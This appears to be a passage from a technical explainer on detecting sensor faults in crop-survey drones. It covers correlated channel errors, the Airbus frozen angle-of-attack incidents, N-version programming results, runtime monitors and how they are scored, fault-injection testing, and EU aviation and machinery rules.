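A near-infrared reading that is 20% too high has a less visible effect, because it makes the model overlook stressed tiles with a true NDVI between 0.59 and 0.65. For example, a tile with red at 0.09 and near-infrared at 0.38 has an NDVI of 0.62 and needs attention. The fault raises the near-infrared reading to 0.456 and the NDVI to 0.67, so the tile looks healthy and the map doesn't mark it. Only the check reveals the fault: the canopy line predicts a near-infrared reflectance of 0.38 for this tile, so the residual is +0.074, or 3.7 spreads.

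The harm also depends on how the grower uses the index. Some growers treat the weakest tenth of a field instead of all tiles below a fixed threshold. If near-infrared readings are 20% low everywhere, q falls by the same proportion in every tile, so the order of the tiles does not change and the grower still treats the same tenth. But if the fault begins halfway through the flight, tiles photographed after that point rank too low, and the sprayer treats the part of the field that the drone covered last.

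## When channels agree and are wrong together

The check in the worked example would detect a near-infrared camera that reads 20% low, because the other four bands would still match a dense, healthy canopy. If all five bands read 20% low, they could still agree with each other, and the residuals might look the same as on a normal flight. The crew would then have a reason to trust readings that are all wrong.

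### From agreement to correctness

Trust in agreeing channels rests on an argument with three premises:

1. Each channel is usually right.
2. The channels' errors are independent, so an error in one does not make an error in another more likely.
3. Independent errors rarely coincide in a way that keeps the channels consistent.

If all three hold, agreement is strong evidence that the readings are correct. Suppose two channels are each wrong on 1% of flights. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.01 × 0.01 of flights, or one in 10,000. Even if two wrong channels always agreed, only about one agreement in 9,800 would be misleading, compared with one reading in 100 from a single channel.

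Whether the first premise holds depends on where the drone flies. An error rate of 1% on test images applies only to fields like those in the test. Two stress models trained on other rice varieties might each mislabel 40% of the plots planted with a new variety. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 36% of plots and both wrong on 16%, so when they agreed, they would be right only 69% of the time.

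The third premise is safer for measurements than for labels. If two faulty altimeters can each be wrong by up to 100 metres in either direction, with every error equally likely, their readings will be within 9 metres of each other only about 9% of the time. But two models that choose between "stressed" and "healthy" always agree when both are wrong. Some sensor faults also produce matching values, for example when two failed channels both output zero.

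The second premise is the hardest to defend. For two channels that are each wrong with probability p, and whose errors have correlation c, the probability that both are wrong is

p² + c × p(1 − p)

The first term is the joint failure rate under independence, and the second is the covariance of the two errors. At p = 0.01 and c = 0.1, the formula gives 0.0001 + 0.00099, or 0.00109, which is about eleven times the independent rate.

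| Error correlation c | Both wrong, per million flights | Chance that the second channel is wrong when the first is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 199 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 1,090 | 10.9% |
| 0.5 | 5,050 | 50.5% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 100% |

Agreement still has some value at c = 0.1. About one agreement in 900 is misleading, which is much better than one reading in 100 but much worse than one in 9,800.

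The errors of two channels can be this correlated even if the channels share no components, because the same plots can be difficult for both. Suppose that two models never mislabel nine tenths of the plots, and that each independently mislabels 10% of the rest, perhaps because those plots lie in shadow. Each model is then wrong on 1% of all plots. Both are wrong on 1% of the shaded tenth, or 0.1% of all plots, which is ten times the 0.01% expected if their errors were independent across all plots.

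### Correlated signals and correlated errors

An agreement check needs channels whose signals are correlated, because otherwise one channel could not predict another. Correlated errors have the opposite effect and hide mistakes. A simple model shows why the two are easy to confuse. Let two channels measure the same quantity s with errors e₁ and e₂:

x₁ = s + e₁ and x₂ = s + e₂

Subtracting one channel's reading from the other leaves e₁ − e₂, the difference between their errors. This cancels the signal, as intended, but it also cancels any error the channels share. If each error has standard deviation n and the two errors have correlation c, the difference has standard deviation n√(2(1 − c)), which falls to zero as c approaches 1.

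It is impossible to tell from the readings alone how much of their correlation comes from shared errors. If the signal's spread is three times that of the errors, the readings have a correlation of 0.90 when the errors are independent and 0.99 when the errors have a correlation of 0.9. By the earlier table of correlations, the second pair looks far better suited to an agreement check. The check would detect a fault in one channel more easily with that pair, but it would be worse at detecting errors that both channels share. A pair with much smaller, independent errors would also have a correlation of 0.99, and only a comparison with the true values can distinguish the two cases.

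All five cameras on a crop drone photograph the same leaves, so their signals are correlated. Their errors can be correlated too, because the cameras share the light sensor, the calibration panel, the power supply, the clock and the processing software. A fault in any of these can be a common-cause failure.

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* notes that software for combining sensors often assumes their faults are independent. This assumption holds reasonably well when, for example, sunlight blinds a camera while a radar keeps measuring distance. It can fail when software freezes or delays the data before the sensors are combined, or when outside conditions and internal wear act together. If the drone's software saved the previous plot's five images again instead of the new ones, the bands would fit together perfectly, but the map would show the wrong plants. An attacker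 who manipulated several sensors could also create false agreement. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that combining sensors does not by itself guarantee robustness, even when an attacker manipulates only one of them.

### One calibration error in five bands

The healthy tile in the worked example has a red reflectance of 0.08 and a near-infrared reflectance of 0.40. If stray light makes the calibration panel look 25% too bright in every band, the software multiplies every reflectance by 0.8. Red becomes 0.064 and near-infrared becomes 0.32. The ratio between them is still 5 and the NDVI is still 0.667, so a check that tests only ratios between bands will not raise an alarm.

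A model that uses only the NDVI gives the same answer as before, but a model that uses the reflectances themselves receives wrong input. If it marks tiles as stressed when near-infrared reflectance is below 0.35, a threshold invented for this example, it will mark this healthy tile as stressed.

The response of a check based on linear regression depends on the constant in the fitted relation. If the relation held before the error, multiplying every band by 0.8 changes the residual by −0.2 times that constant. For the canopy line used earlier, near-infrared = 0.54 − 1.75 × red, the change is −0.108. This is more than five times the assumed spread of 0.02, so the check would raise an alarm wherever the line applies. For the soil line, whose constant is 0.06, the change is only −0.012, and the check would probably not detect the error in any single tile.

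A developer might still prefer ratios because they cancel harmless changes in brightness, such as those from thin cloud. But using ratios removes real alarms along with the false ones. An alarm from the canopy line would also be hard to interpret, because the methods for identifying a single faulty band assume that the other bands are working correctly.

### Frozen sensors on two Airbus flights

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan in southern France, killing all seven people on board. According to *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation* by the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, the crew was checking the aircraft's systems before a German airline returned it to its owner, Air New Zealand.

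The aircraft had three sensors for the angle of attack, the angle between the oncoming air and the aircraft's axis. The A320's flight computers use these sensors to keep the angle from becoming so large that the wings stall and lose much of their lift. Three days before the flight, workers rinsed dust off the fuselage without covering the sensors, as two BEA investigators recount in *Hands across the sea* (David and Sartorius, 2011). Water entered two of the sensors, one on each side of the fuselage, and froze during the cruise.

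Albright (2016) reproduces the BEA's finding that the two sensors stuck within about two minutes of each other, at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. Both angles were normal for the cruise, and they nearly matched because each sensor had stopped close to its last correct reading. The aircraft's monitoring gave no warning. The second premise was false because a single rinse had affected both sensors, and the third was false because of the way ice blocks a sensor.

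Back near Perpignan, the crew tested the stall protection by slowing the aircraft at about 4,000 feet, although Airbus's manual specifies about 14,000 feet. They waited for the protection to engage, but the frozen sensors had disabled it. The stall warning sounded close to the correct angle of attack, which showed that the third sensor was still working. The captain increased thrust and lowered the nose, but soon lost control. The recording ended 62 seconds after the first warning.

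The false agreement was one of several causes. The crew had improvised the test at low altitude without being trained for it. The tail stabiliser had also moved to full nose-up, and the captain did not correct it by hand.

Six years later, a similar fault caused the flight computers of an Airbus A321 to reject the one working sensor. According to the *Interim Report* (2015) of the BFU, the German accident investigation bureau, two of the aircraft's three angle-of-attack sensors froze at almost the same value as it climbed from Bilbao with 109 people on board. The computers compared each sensor with the average of all three and rejected any that deviated too far. If two sensors give the same reading and the third differs by d, the average lies d/3 from the matching pair and 2d/3 from the third. The third therefore always crosses the threshold first, even if it is the only correct one.

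The dive began before that rejection, because the computers were already calculating with only the first two sensors. The permitted angle decreases as the aircraft flies faster, and it fell below the frozen value. When the crew switched off the autopilot, the stall protection pushed the nose down, and the aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet per minute. The crew stopped the descent by pulling the control stick back and had to keep pulling to hold altitude. Technicians on the ground then checked the sensor values and suggested that the two agreeing sensors might be frozen. The crew disabled the protection by switching off one of the units that processed the sensor data, and the aircraft landed safely.

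Investigators found no contamination or damage in the sensors that would explain the blockage, so inspecting each sensor after the flight would not have revealed the cause.

### Independent programmers, shared mistakes

The same argument supports N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a computer takes the majority result. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written independently also fail independently.

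Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million new cases and compared their results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

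Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right in more than 99% of cases. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together in about 127 of the million cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The two methods are mathematically equivalent, but the computer's limited precision made them give different answers in borderline cases. More than one programmer also forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Shared faults occurred across both universities, so a common teacher does not explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others. The shaded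 plots were harder in this way for the two stress models.

The 1,255 cases were not all false agreements. A program failed a case if any of its 241 results was wrong, so two programs could fail the same case with different outputs, and comparing them would reveal the error. The programs were also short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and covered a single application. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the method's reliability may be lower than the independence calculation predicts. Supporters of N-version programming objected to the work, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

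*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) applied the same statistics to 48 programs written by AI agents. Most recorded no failures, but several failed together in 429 cases, while the independence model predicted about 115. Pairing programs from different agents, models or programming languages did not reliably keep them from failing on the same cases. Shared failures were 3.7 times the predicted number, compared with about ten times in 1986, but the two sets of programs had different failure rates, so the lower ratio does not show that AI agents make more varied mistakes than students.

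### Shared errors in cameras and lidars

Different sensors should share fewer errors than different programmers, since a camera records light from the surroundings and a lidar measures the return of its own laser pulses. In the records collected by Cao and colleagues, the camera detector missed 53.6% of the annotated objects in nuScenes, and the lidar detector missed 39.8%. If the misses were independent, both detectors would miss the same object 21.3% of the time. This actually happened for 31.2% of objects, which corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.40.

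Distance partly explains why the detectors missed the same objects, because faraway objects are hard to detect with either sensor. But within each distance band, the detectors still missed more objects together than would be expected if their misses were independent.

| Distance | Camera missed | Lidar missed | Both missed, if independent | Both missed | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
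| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% | 0.51 |

The correlation is lowest at short range, where a miss is most urgent, but even there both detectors missed an object almost twice as often as they would if their misses were independent. Some of the remaining correlation probably comes from objects that are small or partly hidden. The figures describe one pair of detectors, and a better pair could share fewer misses.

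In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) propose two measures of this overlap for systems that run several detectors. Coverage is the share of results that at least one detector gets right, and certainty is the share that all of them get right. The reliability of the combined system must lie between the two under any voting rule, because no vote can recover the right answer if every detector is wrong.

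When only missed objects count as errors, the camera and lidar detectors in nuScenes have a coverage of 68.8% (objects that at least one detects) and a certainty of 37.8% (objects that both detect). The difference of 31 percentage points is their disagreement rate. Both detectors miss the remaining 31.2% of objects, and for these the car receives matching reports of empty space.

Choosing detectors with high coverage reduces shared errors on the test data, but it cannot prove that rare failures are independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs. A crop drone can tolerate a higher failure rate, but even that is hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that two channels are both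 wrong on no more than one flight in 10,000, a team would need about 30,000 flights without a joint failure, which would take more than 570 years at one flight a week.

### Ways to reduce or expose shared errors

Using sensors that work on different physical principles removes some common causes of error. A third angle-of-attack sensor of the same make can freeze along with the first two, but an estimate calculated from the aircraft's weight, speed and acceleration does not depend on a vane that ice can block. On a crop drone, a thermal camera could support the multispectral one, because leaves usually become warmer when a plant lacks water. However, the correlation of 0.40 between camera and lidar misses shows that different physics does not make errors independent. A thermal camera can also share the drone's clock and positioning system, so it could agree with the other bands about a plot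 that the software has put in the wrong place.

The crew can also separate calibration by using one panel for the visible bands and another for the infrared bands. Dirt on one panel then no longer scales all five bands equally, so it will show in the ratios between the two groups. But both panels are in the same light, so a cloud that passes after the crew photographs them can still make every band too dark.

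Two perception models likewise need training data from different fields, with labels from different people. If one agronomist mistook a nutrient shortage for blight in both training sets, both models would learn the mistake. Separate labelling reduces that risk, but the students' programs show that people who work apart can still make the same error. For example, agronomists who follow the same field guide may all misjudge the same unusual leaf.

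An outside reference can reveal an error that all the channels share. The crew could place a second panel of known reflectance in the field and leave it out of the calibration. If its true reflectance is 0.50, the faulty calibration described earlier would give 0.40 in every band. The check works only if the panel's listed reflectance is still correct and the fault is affecting the measurements when the drone photographs the panel.

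Someone also has to act on the result. The A320 near Perpignan had an outside reference of a kind. One computer calculated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, and another from the take-off weight and the fuel burned. Because two sensors were frozen, the results differed, and a cockpit display showed a message to check the weight. According to the findings that Albright reproduces, nobody noticed it. The comparison had worked, but the crew would have had to trace the problem from the weight back to the sensors.

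Comparing readings over time can reveal faults that a comparison at one moment misses. On the A321, the two frozen sensors agreed, but their recorded values stayed constant for about an hour and a half. An aircraft's angle of attack changes with its speed and weight, so a test for constant values could have detected the fault. To detect it before the dive, the test would have had to work within about seven minutes of the second sensor freezing. In a steady cruise, a working sensor's reading may also change very little over seven minutes, so a limit that short could cause false alarms.

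A drone crew could compare each flight with the previous one. If all five bands have become 20% darker in a week, over a gravel road as well as over the crop, a calibration error is more likely than a change in the plants. Rain can darken a road too, so the crew should only compare flights made on dry days. This comparison can't detect a fault that has been present since the first flight, such as the light leak in the wheat camera, which would have looked the same every week.

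Repeated readings also add less evidence than the same number of independent readings would. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a study of lidar object detection, warns that a stated error probability is not guaranteed when successive frames depend on one another. A hundred photographs from one flight share the same panel factors, so an error in those factors will affect all of them in the same way.

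## Acting on an alarm and testing the monitor

When a check raises an alarm, the crew or the machine's software has to decide what to do with the data and with any treatment that depends on it. The best response depends on how likely the alarm is to be real and how serious each kind of mistake would be.

### Choosing a response

For a crop drone, there are six main options.

| Response | When it fits | Main drawback |
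|---|---|---|
| Flag the tile | A few tiles have large residuals, but the flight's medians are normal | Useless unless someone looks at the flags |
| Repeat the pass | The cause may be temporary, such as sun glint or a passing cloud | Uses battery and time, and a lasting fault will return |
| Exclude the band | The check has identified one faulty band, and a tested model can work without it | The substitute model may be less accurate |
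| Withhold the treatment map | The whole flight is in doubt and nobody knows which bands to trust | Delays treatment of plants that need it |
| Land | The fault affects the drone's ability to fly safely | Ends the survey, and a badly chosen landing site can endanger people |
| Ask a person | The evidence fits both a fault and a real change in the crop | Slow, and the person can be wrong too |

Excluding a band takes preparation because a model trained on five bands needs five as input. The Prithvi satellite study found that filling a gap with average values restored only part of the lost accuracy, so the team needs a spare model for each band that might fail, trained without that band and tested in advance. If near-infrared fails, the spare model can't use NDVI either, because NDVI is calculated from near-infrared.

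Delay does little harm in a drone survey, because crop disease usually develops over days. The crew can photograph the panel again and repeat the flight the same afternoon, before anyone treats the crop. A sprayer that acts on its own camera has much less time. If it drives at 3 metres per second and the camera images the ground 2 metres ahead of the nozzles, it has two thirds of a second to respond. Waiting for three successive images to confirm an alarm, at ten images a second, uses 0.2 seconds of that.

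The designer of such a machine must choose its default action beforehand. Closing the nozzles spares healthy plants but leaves diseased ones untreated, while spraying the whole strip treats the diseased plants but also sprays the healthy ones. A vehicle that may have missed a person in its path should normally brake.

A cautious default is safe only while a safe alternative remains. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger et al., 2025) discusses an air taxi that checks its landing pad for people. If the model detects a person who isn't there, the aircraft can hover or fly to another pad, but repeated false detections could use up these alternatives. The designer also has to decide whether the software may switch a model back on after an alarm. One false alarm disables the model for the rest of the flight if the software may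 not do this, but allowing it means the system can switch rapidly between the model and its backup. One remedy is to require a longer run of normal readings before switching back.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose that a local problem, such as a badly aligned photograph, spoils the readings in 1 tile in 1,000. The monitor flags 95% of the spoiled tiles and 1% of the sound ones. Over ten maps of 10,000 tiles each, the expected numbers are:

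| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoiled tiles | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Sound tiles | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All tiles | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 flags are real, or about 9%. The monitor is right about most tiles of either kind, but sound tiles are so common that 1% of them far outnumber the spoiled ones. In general,

share of flags that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

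where π is the share of spoiled tiles, d the probability of flagging a spoiled tile and f the probability of flagging a sound one. When problems are rare, reducing f helps much more than raising d. Flagging every spoiled tile would leave the share at 9%, while cutting false flags from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 49%.

There are more than ten false flags for every real one, so responding to every flag is worthwhile only if ignoring a real one does over ten times as much harm as reacting to a false one. Taking a second look at a tile may meet that condition, but cancelling treatment of a whole field because of one flag usually will not. An unflagged tile has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being spoiled, but this figure applies only to the kind of problem in the example, not to errors shared by all the bands.

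Requiring a flag to persist can remove most false alarms. Suppose the drone repeats the pass and the software keeps only tiles flagged both times. If the two results are independent, about 90 of the 100 spoiled tiles remain flagged, along with 10 sound ones, so 90% of the remaining flags are real. However, the monitor now misses 10 spoiled tiles instead of 5. If half of the false flags come from puddles that are still there on the second pass, about 505 sound tiles remain flagged and only 15% of the flags are real. Flying the second pass at a different time of day or from another direction removes more of the false flags caused by light and viewing angle, but not those caused by puddles.

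A fault in a whole band is easier to confirm because it affects most of the map. A sound flight produces about 100 flags, give or take 10 if the tiles are independent, while a badly faulty band can produce thousands. A decision based on the whole flight can therefore have a much lower false-alarm rate. If 1 flight in 100 has a faulty band, and the whole-flight alarm is triggered by 95% of faulty flights and 0.1% of sound ones, 91% of alarms are real, which is strong enough evidence to withhold a treatment map. But the whole-flight count would miss the local problem in the table, because ten spoiled tiles add only nine or ten flags, which is within the normal variation.

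A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is also hard to verify. To confirm it with 95% confidence, a team would need about 3,000 fault-free flights with no false alarms. A small team will have to rely on an estimate, and should record how many of its alarms turn out to be real.

### Judging a monitor by its consequences

Detection accuracy does not show how much harm a monitor prevents. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) proposed three measures based on what happens to the whole system. Let S be its average safety score over a set of test cases and M its average score for getting the job done. Then

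safety gain = S(model with monitor) − S(model alone)

residual hazard = S(perfect model) − S(model with monitor)

availability cost = M(model alone) − M(model with monitor)

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the hazard of using the model without a monitor.

Guerin and colleagues applied the measures to a simulated car that had to brake for a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars. The monitor stopped the car if the image had too little contrast or if the detections changed implausibly between frames. They ran the scene 53 times with various kinds of image damage.

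They also studied a drone that has lost its position and must land in a city. A model labels a low-resolution image from the drone's camera and proposes circular landing sites without roads or buildings. The monitor examines each site again at full resolution and rejects any that contains a forbidden pixel. If no site is left, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is. The test used 70 original images and five damaged versions of each, for a total of 420.

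The researchers scored each monitor twice, first by the errors it caught and then by the outcome.

| Task and scoring | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, detection errors caught | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Car, collisions prevented | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |
| Drone, unsafe sites rejected | 0.805 | 0.195 | Not scored |
| Drone, safety of the final choice | 0.108 | 0.212 | Not scored |

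By the first score, the car's monitor removed three quarters of the hazard with little loss. By the second, it prevented only half of the collisions, which would have occurred in 15% of the runs without it, and it cut the car's driving time by 80%. Driving time fell so much partly because the car did not start again after an alarm, so a single false alarm ended the run.

The drone's monitor rejected about 80% of the unsafe sites but removed only a third of the hazard. Rejecting a safe site can force the drone to choose a worse one or open its parachute over a road, and in some cases the monitor made the landing more dangerous. The team did not score availability because safety is the only aim of an emergency landing. The results date from 2022 and come from simple monitors, so they are more useful as an example of how to score a monitor than as a guide to how well current monitors work.

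Guerin and colleagues also examined the common practice of scoring a monitor by how many damaged images it detects, which assumes that the model is always right on normal images and never usable on damaged ones. A developer who scores an agreement check only by how many damaged bands it detects makes the same assumption, even though some faults don't affect the stress map.

For a crop map, harm could be measured as the area treated wrongly. Suppose that 5 of 500 flights have a faulty near-infrared band, and that each faulty map would lead a sprayer to treat 0.6 hectares of healthy plants, or 3 hectares in total. A monitor that catches four of the five faults prevents 2.4 hectares of needless spraying. If it also withholds the maps from 10 sound flights, the crew has to repeat those flights or treat the fields late. Only 4 of the 14 alarms then point to real faults. The monitor may still be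 worth having if a repeat flight takes half an hour, but it may not be if rain is coming and the fungicide has to go on that day.

### Testing with injected faults

Real faults are too rare for a team to wait for enough of them to test a monitor. Fault injection instead uses software to add artificial faults to fault-free recordings. The toolkit released with *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* does this for driving data. Of its 94 routines, 41 are for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar.

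The tester controls how severe a fault is and how long it lasts. Faults that can vary in strength have four levels, from mild to extreme. For example, a delayed camera image arrives one, two, four or eight frames late, or 0.1 to 0.8 seconds at ten images a second. Each fault lasts for an unbroken series of frames, called a burst, with fault-free frames before and after the test sequence. A fault can grow from mild to extreme during a burst, for instance to imitate an ageing laser. A crack in a lens keeps the same shape throughout a burst, while passing disturbances change from frame to frame.

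The software also records the random seed used to create each fault, so another team can repeat the test exactly and measure how often and how quickly a different monitor detects the faults.

Such tests can show that a monitor misses mild blur and catches severe blur, but not how often either occurs in real driving. The toolkit's developers have not calibrated the severity levels against worn or damaged sensors, so "severe" does not correspond to a known amount of wear or damage. They advise reading the results as evidence of a monitor's sensitivity, not as safety figures. A monitor trained on artificial faults also needs testing on real ones, since it may have learned to recognise the particular patterns the software adds.

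Testers can also inject only faults that someone has thought of, and few would have included the light leak in the wheat camera. The toolkit applies at most one routine to each frame, and only nine routines combine several causes. It also processes camera, lidar and radar data separately, so a tester has to schedule matching faults in each to imitate a common-cause failure.

An equivalent for crop bands should alter the raw images, before calibration and alignment, because halving the near-infrared values on the finished map might simulate a loss of sensitivity that calibration would have removed. The routines could simulate a dirty lens, a bad panel factor, swapped bands, images from the wrong plot, and a light-sensor error that affects all five bands. To set realistic severities, someone would have to measure cameras in a laboratory after several seasons of use.

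The test recordings would also need to include flooded and diseased fields at different growth stages, because a monitor might mistake these real changes for faults. To calculate the safety gain, the testers would need to know which plants were actually sick, so they could work out how much land a sprayer would have treated wrongly if it had followed each faulty map.

### Monitors in flight

A deliberate physical fault is a useful intermediate test between a fault simulated in software and real wear. Torens and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) created one by sticking three layers of transparent tape over a drone's camera lens. They did this for the last of twelve test flights near Cochstedt in October 2022, which used a six-rotor drone in place of an air taxi and mannequins in place of people.

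The main purpose of the flights was to test a monitor of the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a model is supposed to work. For this person detector, the conditions were an altitude of 20 to 50 metres, a speed of up to 10 metres per second, a camera tilt of up to 10 degrees and a position inside the permitted area. On six of the flights, the drone was deliberately flown outside at least one of these limits.

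The team labelled 587 of the 6,993 images by hand. Across all the flights, the detector had a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.51. For images taken within the limits, these rose to 0.96 and 0.87. The improvement is large partly because some flights went far outside the limits, such as those at an altitude of 80 metres or with the camera tilted by 45 degrees. The monitor would help less if an operator stayed closer to the limits.

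A second monitor measured properties of the images. The tape hardly affected brightness, saturation or entropy (the team's measure of contrast), but it greatly reduced the amount of edges. On a scale from 0 to 1, the edge measure was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 on the other flights. A threshold between those values would separate the two groups, although a thin film of dust would be harder to detect than three layers of tape. A crop team could likewise test an agreement check by taping over one of the five lenses.

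DLR's monitors added their results to the video that an operator watched on the ground, and had no connection to the autopilot. The European research project SESAME instead designed a system in which the monitors' results determine what a drone does next. *Multi-Partner Project* (Nikolaou, Savva and colleagues, 2025) describes the system's use on three search-and-rescue drones. One monitor estimates the probability that the battery, processor or rotors will fail. Another compares recent camera images with the training data, and others examine the model's internal values or check for cyber-attacks.

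Each monitor's result supports guarantees such as "high reliability" or "position accurate to half a metre". A set of rules called conditional safety certificates combines these guarantees and selects an action for each drone: continue, hold position, return to base or make an emergency landing. If one drone has to stop, the system can give its tasks to the others. When the person detector is uncertain, another component estimates how serious it would be to miss someone in the area. The drone scans the area again if the risk is high and moves on if it is low.

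In one test, the uncertainty at high altitude exceeded an assumed limit of 90%, so the drone descended. The uncertainty fell to about 75%, and the search was then 99.8% accurate. Nikolaou and colleagues give no accuracy for the higher altitude, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

Another test simulated a battery fault that cut the charge from 80% to 40%. The drone would have returned to base for a new battery without the monitors, but with them it kept flying until its estimated probability of failure reached 0.9, by which time it had completed its mission. This raised availability from 80% to 91%. But a drone that keeps flying until it is 90% likely to fail could crash, and a full evaluation would have to count that risk as residual hazard.

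### What European rules require

Torens and colleagues quote the monitoring objectives in the 2024 guidance on AI from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). An applicant should design the system to monitor whether its inputs stay within the range and distribution for which the developer guarantees the model's performance, and whether its outputs meet the required performance and confidence level. The system should also warn the user about unsafe operating conditions early enough for the user to act, and record the data needed to explain its behaviour afterwards. If these and the other safeguards leave too much risk, the applicant has to add another layer of protection, such as a backup that takes over when the monitor disables the model.

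An agreement check could help meet the objective for inputs. EASA's definition of the operational design domain allows the permitted range of one parameter to depend on the value of another, and an agreement check applies the same principle to spectral bands. The developer would still have to justify the chosen relation and tolerance. Werner (2026) notes in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about a system's operation into requirements for the model. The objectives concern aviation safety, so on a crop drone they are more relevant to a model that helps fly the aircraft than to one that only maps crop stress.

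EASA also suggests monitoring a model's output with an independent system. In *A Concept for Increasing Trustworthiness in Deep Learning Perception for UAS*, Schmidt, Rüter and colleagues propose using trusted map data for this, because extra sensors add weight and use power. Their software would compare the streets and buildings a drone's model detects with those on the map. A similar comparison with a farmer's planting map might reveal that all five bands show the wrong field.

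In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that the consultation would last three months and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026.

The main new law for farm machinery is the EU Machinery Regulation, which becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023). Until then, manufacturers can follow the older Machinery Directive, which was written on the assumption that every mobile machine has a driver or operator. Tractors may come under separate rules, because the 2021 proposal for the Regulation, as reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)202*, appears to exclude vehicles covered by the EU's tractor regulation.

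The Regulation's text on EUR-Lex requires that a fault in a control system's hardware or logic not lead to a hazardous situation. The same applies to any change that a machine makes to its own settings, including while it is learning. The general requirements for control systems do not prescribe an agreement check, but the rule on settings could restrict a check that refits its relation between channels during use, if a safety function depends on that check. For machines with self-evolving behaviour, the manufacturer must also make it possible to record data on the software's safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year.

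An autonomous mobile machine must, where relevant, have a supervisory function that sends information to a remote supervisor and alerts them to dangerous or unforeseen situations. The supervisor may only stop or start the machine or move it to a safe position and state. The machine must not operate while the supervisory function is inactive. Its own control system must still perform the safety functions, so a manufacturer can't leave them to a supervisor who responds to alarms.

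Sprayers must meet additional requirements. The operator must be able to stop spraying immediately, and the manufacturer must design the machine to deposit the product on "target areas" and minimise losses elsewhere. The section on sprayers does not define "target area", so it is unclear whether the term includes healthy plants that a faulty stress map has marked for treatment.
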